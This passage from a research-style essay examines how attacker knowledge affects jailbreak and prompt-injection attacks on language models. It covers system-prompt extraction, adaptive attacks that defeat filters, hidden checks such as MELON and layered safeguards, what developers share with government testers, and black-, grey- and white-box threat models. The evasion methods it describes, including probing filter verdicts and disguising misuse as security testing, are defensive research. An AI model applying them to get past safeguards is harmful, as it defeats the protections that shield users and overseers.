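The competitions give people more time but less information, because Gray Swan hides the models' identities. A contestant can't look up which attacks worked on an earlier version or choose a surrogate from the same developer. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 contestants succeeded at least once.

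Contestants are invited to attack, so they face little penalty for failing. On average, each made about 1,230 unsuccessful attempts. If a commercial service flagged half of those and closed an account after 100 flags, as in the illustrative calculation above, the average contestant would have lost six accounts.

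## Knowledge of the defence

An attacker may know a language model well but know nothing about the safeguards around it. Cryptographers have long debated how much a defender should rely on such ignorance. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Its users would keep secret only the key, a short piece of information they could memorize and change at will. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

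If an army uses one cipher everywhere, the enemy will probably learn how it works eventually. The army can respond by issuing a new key if security depends only on the key, but if security depends on the design, it has to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone who uses it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning by recommending that a defence be tested against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who can work out the unmodified output can subtract it to find the list.

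A good key must also be hard to guess. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

### What could serve as the key

Some researchers have built secret keys into image classifiers. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), one processing step depends on a secret key and everything else is public. An attacker who could see that step's output could easily discover the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) puts different keys into different copies of a classifier, so that an image altered to fool one copy doesn't fool another. An attacker with access to one copy can still attack it by observing its inputs and outputs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how the system transforms each image before classifying it. Replacing the key requires retraining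 the model, which takes far longer than changing a password.

The safeguards of a language model usually have no component that someone designed as a key. The nearest equivalents are things that providers already keep secret:

| Possible secret | Hard to guess? | Easy to replace? | Hidden during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Exact wording yes, general content no | Yes | No, models often disclose it |
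| A filter's rules | Mostly no | Usually only by retraining the filter | No, each verdict reveals a little |
| A hidden check | Its wording yes, its method less so | Its wording yes, its method no | Only partly |
| The model's weights | Yes | No | Mostly |

An attacker can guess much of what a filter blocks from the kinds of harm that providers openly try to prevent. The filter's general design may also be public. For example, Anthropic has described using real-time classifiers to block harmful uses and more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks. The attacker can then use the filter's verdicts to find the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, as AISI's one-bit attack did with a few hundred dollars' worth of queries.

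Nobody can guess billions of weights, and attackers have recovered only small parts of them through APIs. But a provider can't quickly replace stolen weights, and an attacker with a good surrogate model may not need the original weights.

### How well system prompts stay secret

A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so it passes the replacement test more easily than the other three, but it is the hardest of the four to keep secret. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to get 41 commercial models to disclose their system prompts through ordinary conversation, with 20 attempts at each. They counted an extraction as successful if the text was consistent both across repeated attempts with one strategy and across different strategies. All 41 models reached the required consistency score of 0.7.

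Consistent text is not necessarily accurate, since a model could invent the same plausible instructions every time. About 27% of the models misidentified their own developer, so some of what they disclosed may not have come from a real prompt. The researchers also used an API, where the customer can often write the system prompt, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to disclose.

The comparisons with known prompts are more convincing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed its main instructions when asked. The text recovered for one of its subagents had a similarity score of 0.94 with a copy that others had extracted from the installed software. In a controlled test on four leading models, adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while adding instructions that described known extraction methods lowered it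 by 18.4%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a stolen system prompt helps an attacker by revealing when the model makes exceptions to its safety rules. Their experiments measured prompt extraction but not how much the extracted prompts helped with later jailbreaks. Even so, a provider that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would write its system prompt as if attackers could read it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

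Many developers test a defence with a fixed set of old attacks, but adaptive attacks are a much harder test. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They distinguish three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output scores, and black-box with only its final output.

They used gradients against just one of the defences. In their other automated attacks, a language model proposed inputs and improved them using the results. These were the highest success rates they reported for the automated attacks:

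| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
| Training the model on attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% against Meta-SecAlign |
| Separate filter models | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret information | Over 80% against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

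The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, so it isn't quite the same kind of rate.

In their designers' own tests, most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign, for example, stopped all but 2% of a fixed set of attacks. A developer who saw only that result would have been falsely reassured, just like one whose gradient attack had failed for technical reasons.

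The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each one on the tasks its designers had chosen. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

### Defences with a hidden check

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives each incoming text to a detector model, with instructions to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, so Data Sentinel flags the text.

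Data Sentinel's word would pass all three tests for a key, because a provider could choose a new random one for every input. But Nasr and colleagues found texts that passed the check and still changed what the main model did, without having to learn the word. Data Sentinel therefore lacks the guarantee of a well-designed cipher, which makes it infeasible to read a message without the key.

MELON protects AI agents that use tools, such as email. It runs the agent twice on the same tool outputs, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarize those outputs. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the tool outputs and not from the user, so MELON flags the action.

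Nasr and colleagues tested MELON with two levels of attacker knowledge. An automated search given no information about MELON's hidden second run succeeded in 76% of attacks on an agent using Llama-3.3-70B. With full details of MELON's published method and its code, the search succeeded in 95%.

Keeping the check secret therefore raised the share of failed attacks from 5% to 24%, but about three in four attacks still succeeded. The uninformed search succeeded because it came across texts that caused the harmful action only in the first run, which the informed search looked for deliberately. The comparison covers one defence and one model, so the gap of 19 percentage points is not a general measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker.

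### Knowledge and skill

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of scenarios used to compare them with the automated search, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

The participants had limited information about the systems they attacked, so skill can make up for a lack of knowledge. However, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, so the result compares a large group with one program and doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. The participants also got useful feedback, because they could see the agent's reasoning and tool use after each attempt.

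Skilled attackers might do even better if they knew the defence, so Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

### Layered filters

Many leading services combine refusal training with input and output filters. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built such a system from open-weight models and tested how its resistance depended on what the attacker could see.

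The researchers gave the defender an advantage by letting the filters reject 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most real services. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively then failed on every request in an especially harmful set. They responded by designing an attack that deals with the components of a layered system separately.

An attacker who could query the system and see which component had blocked each attempt succeeded on 71% of the requests. A second attacker, who prepared on a stand-in system with simpler filters, succeeded on 33%. This attacker needed to send the target only 40 versions of each request, so the provider would have had fewer chances to notice the preparation.

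The difference between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of how much access to the target helps an attacker. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the transferred attacks by checking which ones worked on the target's individual filters. An attacker with no access couldn't do that and might have succeeded less often. On the other hand, the first attack took 507 hours to prepare on a single AI chip and the second took only 15, so more effort on the stand-in might have narrowed the gap.

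McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers hide which component blocked a request, for example by making all refusals look alike. They also advise against releasing a service's filters or closely related ones, and suggest training the filters on private data. An attacker would then find it harder to build a good surrogate.

### The argument over obscurity

These recommendations support a limited form of security through obscurity. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its details become known, and a defender can meet that standard while keeping the details secret.

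Keeping the details of a defence secret can be useful because most attackers have little time and, on a commercial service, lose their account if they trigger too many flags. The results for MELON and for layered filters suggest that attackers fail more often when they know less. Publishing the details would save every attacker some work. Even filters that experts can defeat have some value because, as Nasr and colleagues accept, they stop unsophisticated attacks.

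The benefit of secrecy can disappear quickly because attackers share what they learn. Suppose it takes 40 hours to work out how a hidden check operates. A hundred attackers working separately would spend 4,000 hours on it, but if the first to succeed posts the answer online, the other 99 need almost no time. A provider with a replaceable key could make attackers repeat the work by changing the key, but a provider whose secret is the design of the check would have to build a new check.

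Secrecy can also mislead the defender. If testers know as little as ordinary attackers, a low attack success rate could mean that the design is strong or that nobody has discovered the secret yet. For example, a defence might stop 95% of uninformed attacks but only 40% of informed ones. A developer who tested only uninformed attacks would not know that one leak could raise an attacker's success rate from 5% to 60%.

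For this reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists. They call such attackers "zero-knowledge", a narrower use of the term than Biggio and Roli's. Resisting these attackers is the minimum a defence must do to be useful.

A developer can get most of the advantages of both secrecy and disclosure by withholding details of a defence from the public and giving them to trusted testers. A test with informed attackers shows what could happen after a leak. A second test with uninformed attackers would show how much protection the secrecy adds.

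### What developers tell outside testers

OpenAI and Anthropic took this approach when they worked with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies described in September 2025 what they had shared, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025):

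| | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Prototypes of safeguards | Prototypes of safeguards |
| Models with protections removed | Yes | Yes, along with partly and fully protected versions |
| Written information | Details of safeguard design and internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities and detailed content policy |
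| Feedback during tests | The reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The filters' scores |

UK AISI confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Neither company's list includes the models' weights, so the testers did not have perfect knowledge. But they knew far more than an ordinary customer, and Anthropic's filters gave them scores rather than just flags. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts.

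AISI's tests led to more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack the testers' access and find some of these failures much harder to discover. By the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many flags while developing it. An ordinary user doing the same would probably have lost their account.

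Anthropic reports that its documentation helped testers concentrate on the most promising areas. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. Neither announcement compares these testers with an equally skilled group that lacked the information, so the results don't show how much of their success came from knowing the defence.

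Even well-informed testers can misjudge a defence at first. Early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the system's design. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released product but initially thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

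OpenAI has given other outside organizations some of the same access, including early versions of models, selected evaluation results and models with fewer safeguards. It has also let several of them see the models' reasoning.

Developers also use automated attacks on a large scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to tests by human experts and outside organizations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on internal and external testing. The strength of such evidence depends on what the testers knew as well as how long they worked.

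Company rules on confidential information can affect what outsiders learn. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of the three researchers said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

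Governments can restrict testers' access too. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and made it available only to a group of US organizations.

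## Hard cases for the white-box and black-box labels

AISI's testers had documents on how the safeguards worked but not the models' weights. Under the general definitions in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, they were grey-box attackers. Someone who has a model's weights and lacks only its training data is also a grey-box attacker under those definitions, although the two attackers can do very different things.

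### Competing definitions

NIST's general definition of "white-box" requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, but its section on evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. Someone who has downloaded a Llama model but doesn't have its training data is therefore a grey-box attacker under the general definition and a white-box attacker under the evasion section.

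MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit still updates, defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the "class ontology", meaning the categories a classifier can choose from. This definition leaves out the training data and includes a list of categories that a chatbot doesn't have.

Definitions of a black-box attacker differ more. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, have one of the narrowest. The table compares it with those of the two catalogues and three papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection:

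| Source | What a black-box attacker may have |
|---|---|
| NIST | Answers to queries, with or without confidence scores |
| MITRE | Access through an API, and in "black-box transfer" also proxy models that the attacker can inspect fully |
| Nasr and colleagues | Text alone in one setting, text and token scores in another |
| *SoK* | Replies, repeated attempts and surrogate models |
| Chen and colleagues, on TriageFuzz | Text alone, and an open-weight model unrelated to the target |
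| Huang and colleagues | Text alone, with no knowledge of the architecture and no similar data |

Nasr and colleagues call an attacker who sees token probabilities black-box, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* calls the same attacker grey-box. The difference matters because attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments needed far fewer queries when token scores were available.

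Chen and colleagues call their setting "strict" because the attacker can observe only the target's inputs and outputs. They also assume that the attacker's own model shares no architecture, parameters or training data with the target. Outsiders can't check this assumption for GPT-4o, one of their targets, and two models trained on public web text probably share some training data. The attacker can learn a lot about the target even from another developer's model. When Chen and colleagues used several open models' internal representations to estimate how likely each prompt was to cause a refusal, the models' rankings often correlated at close to 0.9. But the test mixed harmful and harmless prompts, and any two models that can distinguish them will agree to a large extent.

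Researchers use the grey-box label least. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) classifies 65 studies of models that accept images, sound or video. It counts 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box and 4 as grey-box, with 9 covering several levels of access. If other researchers define black-box as loosely as the table suggests, the 36 black-box studies probably include many attackers with partial knowledge.

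### Five attackers who don't fit

The following table describes five attackers in more detail. In all five cases the attacker wants a jailbreak and has no inside help:

| Target | Knowledge tuple | Feedback | Query budget | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model behind a secret filter | Model: (D̂, X, f, w); filter: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Everything from a private copy, but only a reply or a block from the service | Large on the private copy, small on the service | Complete for refusal training, none for the filter |
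| Private fine-tune of a public base model | (D̂, X, f, ŵ), where ŵ is the base model's weights | Replies, sometimes with token probabilities | Whatever the company allows | The base model's refusals, but not later changes |
| Served model whose answers trained a public one | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), where ŵ is the public model's weights | Replies from the target, everything from the public model | Whatever the provider allows | Little, since the public model may refuse differently |
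| Anonymous model on a public comparison site | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with the target's identity also unknown | Replies, often next to another model's | Small, and divided among changing models | None, including whether there is a filter |
| Open-weight model too large for the attacker's computer | (D̂, X, f, w) | Everything in principle, nothing in practice without a hosted copy | None at home, and what the attacker can afford elsewhere | In the weights, but the attacker can't study it |

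**A secret filter.** When a service runs an open-weight model behind a secret filter, the attacker has white-box access to the model and black-box access to the filter. Together, these help the attacker work out which component blocked a prompt, which neither label suggests. They can run the blocked prompt many times on their own copy of the model, and if the copy usually answers, the filter or the company's system prompt is probably responsible. McKenzie and colleagues advised providers to hide which component blocked a request, but a provider that uses a well-known open model can't fully do so.

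**A private fine-tune.** MITRE's *Model*, an entry in the same catalogue, notes that organizations often download an open model and tune it on a smaller private dataset. The tuple matches Biggio and Roli's surrogate-data case, except that the attacker has the weights the target was tuned from instead of a surrogate trained from scratch. The notation puts the same hat on both estimates, so it doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters because Tan, Wen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often on average with the base model's weights than with other models' weights.

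Huang and colleagues count knowledge of the base model as grey-box. Their grey-box attacker also knows the fine-tuning method and the number of fine-tuning examples, and has data similar to the private fine-tuning data. Both the black-box and grey-box attackers try to learn a fact about the private data as a whole, such as the share of female patients in a set of medical conversations. The black-box attacker has the model write many conversations and counts how many involve women. The grey-box attacker fine-tunes models on data with different shares of women, then learns how the share affects the words the models use.

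The grey-box method was particularly effective when the model had learned to write only the doctor's answers and the patient's sex appeared mainly in the questions. Simple counting was highly effective when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. This doesn't contradict the worst-case argument, because a grey-box attacker can also count, but it does mean the label on a published attack is a poor guide to how well the attack works.

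**A public imitation.** MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes an attacker who copies a private model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Here, somebody else has already done this and published the copy. Angell and colleagues trained each of their students on 52,000 of a teacher's responses. An attacker who downloads such a student benefits from 52,000 queries without sending any. MITRE would call the attack black-box transfer, but it falls outside the setting Chen and colleagues describe, because a model trained on the target's answers isn't independent of it.

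**An anonymous model.** An attacker who doesn't know which model a site uses is black-box under every definition in the first table, at least at the start. But the attacker may be missing very little information. If the model is equally likely to be any of 20 well-known ones, identifying it takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. Zheng and colleagues found that asking a model its name is unreliable. Its behavior is a better clue, and Huang and colleagues mention earlier work that used word frequencies, among other signs, to tell which public model was behind an interface. If the model turns out to be open-weight, the attacker can download it and go from almost no knowledge to nearly perfect knowledge, even though the site allows nothing new.

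**Weights without computing power.** An attacker can have a model's weights but lack the hardware to use them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes, about 40 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Even on a machine that could evaluate one candidate per second, a GCG search of 256,000 evaluations would take about three days for a single request. This attacker is white-box under MITRE's definition, which mentions only knowledge, but grey-box under NIST's general definition, because they lack the training data. Nasr and colleagues require a white-box attacker to be able to compute gradients, so this attacker would qualify only after renting a larger machine.

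That requirement mixes knowledge with resources, but it suits Nasr and colleagues' purpose, which is only to find out whether a defence can be broken. In their view, a defence that a cluster of chips can break in a day offers no real security. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues want researchers to also consider the running time on the attacker's own machine. For someone with one graphics card, that time may matter more than the number of queries.

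### Whether real attackers compute gradients

All these definitions come from people who study attacks, and some critics doubt that they describe real attackers. The best-known critique is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and other researchers from industry and universities. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

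Part of Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate a bank or an online shop to steal passwords. The detector sent cases it classified with low confidence to human analysts. According to NIST, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample would miss a gradient attack that pushed a page well past the decision boundary, because the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence and not sent it to the analysts.

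Other cases NIST describes are equally low-tech. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people who wore masks or held up pictures or videos of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Gradient attacks are hardly possible against some systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can neither access the gradients of a company's intrusion detector nor query it. The paper considers blind changes to network traffic more practical, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks add too little protection there to justify their overhead.

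Query budgets in research can also be unrealistic. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. All six types of attack they considered, including evasion, were possible in practice for at least some systems, but research often assumed that attackers could make more queries than real systems allow or control a large share of the training data. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers did worse against real cloud services than in earlier papers, which had reported success rates above 95% in under 1,000 queries.

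The survey is less informative about chatbots because Grosse and colleagues didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and many of the systems it covered had restricted access. Anyone can open an account with a leading chatbot and send prompts, limited only by price, rate limits and bans. Researchers share some of Grosse's concerns about these limits. Chen and colleagues designed TriageFuzz to use few queries because most earlier attacks assumed large budgets, while providers limit usage and may suspend accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks.

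### The case for worst-case tests

Defenders of worst-case tests can accept all of this evidence. Criminals use the easiest method that works, so their methods show what was enough to beat existing defences. If blurring an image gets a phishing page past a detector, attackers have no reason to compute gradients. Once the detector's owner fixes that weakness, they may turn to a harder method. Similarly, AISI's testers broke one model with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for its successor.

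Nasr and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, whether or not such an attacker exists. But they don't equate the worst case with access to gradients, since they observe that the best attacks in computer security have rarely come from algorithms alone and that people still outperform automated attacks on language models. A test that uses gradients but no human attackers could therefore be both unrealistic and too easy to pass.

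The gradient may also matter less than the search it guides. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows the same steps as GCG but picks changes at random instead of using gradients. That attacker needs more attempts but could find the same weakness. If so, defenders can use gradient attacks to quickly find flaws that real attackers might discover more slowly.

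The public record to mid-2026 mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues on how attackers behave. In its July 2026 release, MITRE marks manual changes to an input as "Realized", but white-box optimization, black-box optimization and transfer from proxy models only as "Demonstrated". These terms suggest that real attackers have used the first method and the others are known from tests. MITRE lists all four under predictive AI, so the ratings are weaker evidence about chatbots, but it also marks prompt injection typed directly by a user as "Realized".

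In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. The attackers had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping with defensive security tests. This required skill in writing prompts but no knowledge of the weights.

Incident reports can't establish whether attackers develop their prompts on open-weight models, because a provider sees only what reaches its service. It would have no record of the search that produced a prompt, and a well-written prompt might look like the work of a person. Criminals can also avoid needing a jailbreak by retraining an open-weight model. Worst-case tests are meant to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so these reports don't show that the tests are useless. But a company deciding which attack to defend against first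 would do better to start with those that appear in incident reports.

### What auditors need to see

Auditors have a different task from criminals and less time to do it. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. With access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

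Gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, which weakens this argument's claim about stronger attacks. Its points about fine-tuning and studying activations don't depend on such attacks. There is also practical support for outside-the-box access, such as access to a developer's documents, because Anthropic reported that its documents helped government testers.

Because developers worry that sharing weights will lead to theft, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through a special interface without receiving a copy of the weights. These auditors would be another hard case. They could compute gradients but not read the parameters, so they would lack white-box access under MITRE's definition even though they could do most of what a white-box attacker does. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access, because a clean result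 means little if readers don't know how thoroughly the auditors could examine the model.

### Three labels or a full profile

The alternative to the labels is to state each attacker's full profile. For AISI's one-bit attack, "black-box" fairly describes the researchers' access to Anthropic's filters. A full profile would also include the 660,000 queries to those filters, the single bit of feedback from each, the accounts exempt from bans, and the existing jailbreak for the main model. To judge whether a customer could repeat the attack, a provider needs those details more than the label.

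However, profiles are harder to compare than labels. With eight items (the four parts of the tuple, feedback, queries, computing power and knowledge of the defence) and only three possible values for each, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible profiles. Few papers would share one, and anyone grouping 65 studies for a survey would have to merge most of the profiles again. The three labels fit in a table heading, and readers from other fields already know them.

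A detailed profile can also describe an attacker who doesn't exist. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) rated 85 papers on AI agent security from 0 to 5. The papers averaged 4.1 for threat-model clarity but only 2.9 for real-world applicability.

*SoK* offers a workable compromise in its table of jailbreak methods, which keeps the labels in one column and adds others for feedback and for what the attacker needs. The table lists both PAIR and CipherChat as black-box, but PAIR needs the target's replies and a second language model, while CipherChat needs neither. It also marks black-box attacks that use a surrogate. The most useful additions would be columns for the number of queries and for what the attacker knows about the defence. A service with several components would also need a separate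 row for each, because a single label can't describe an attacker who has the model's weights but has never seen the filter.
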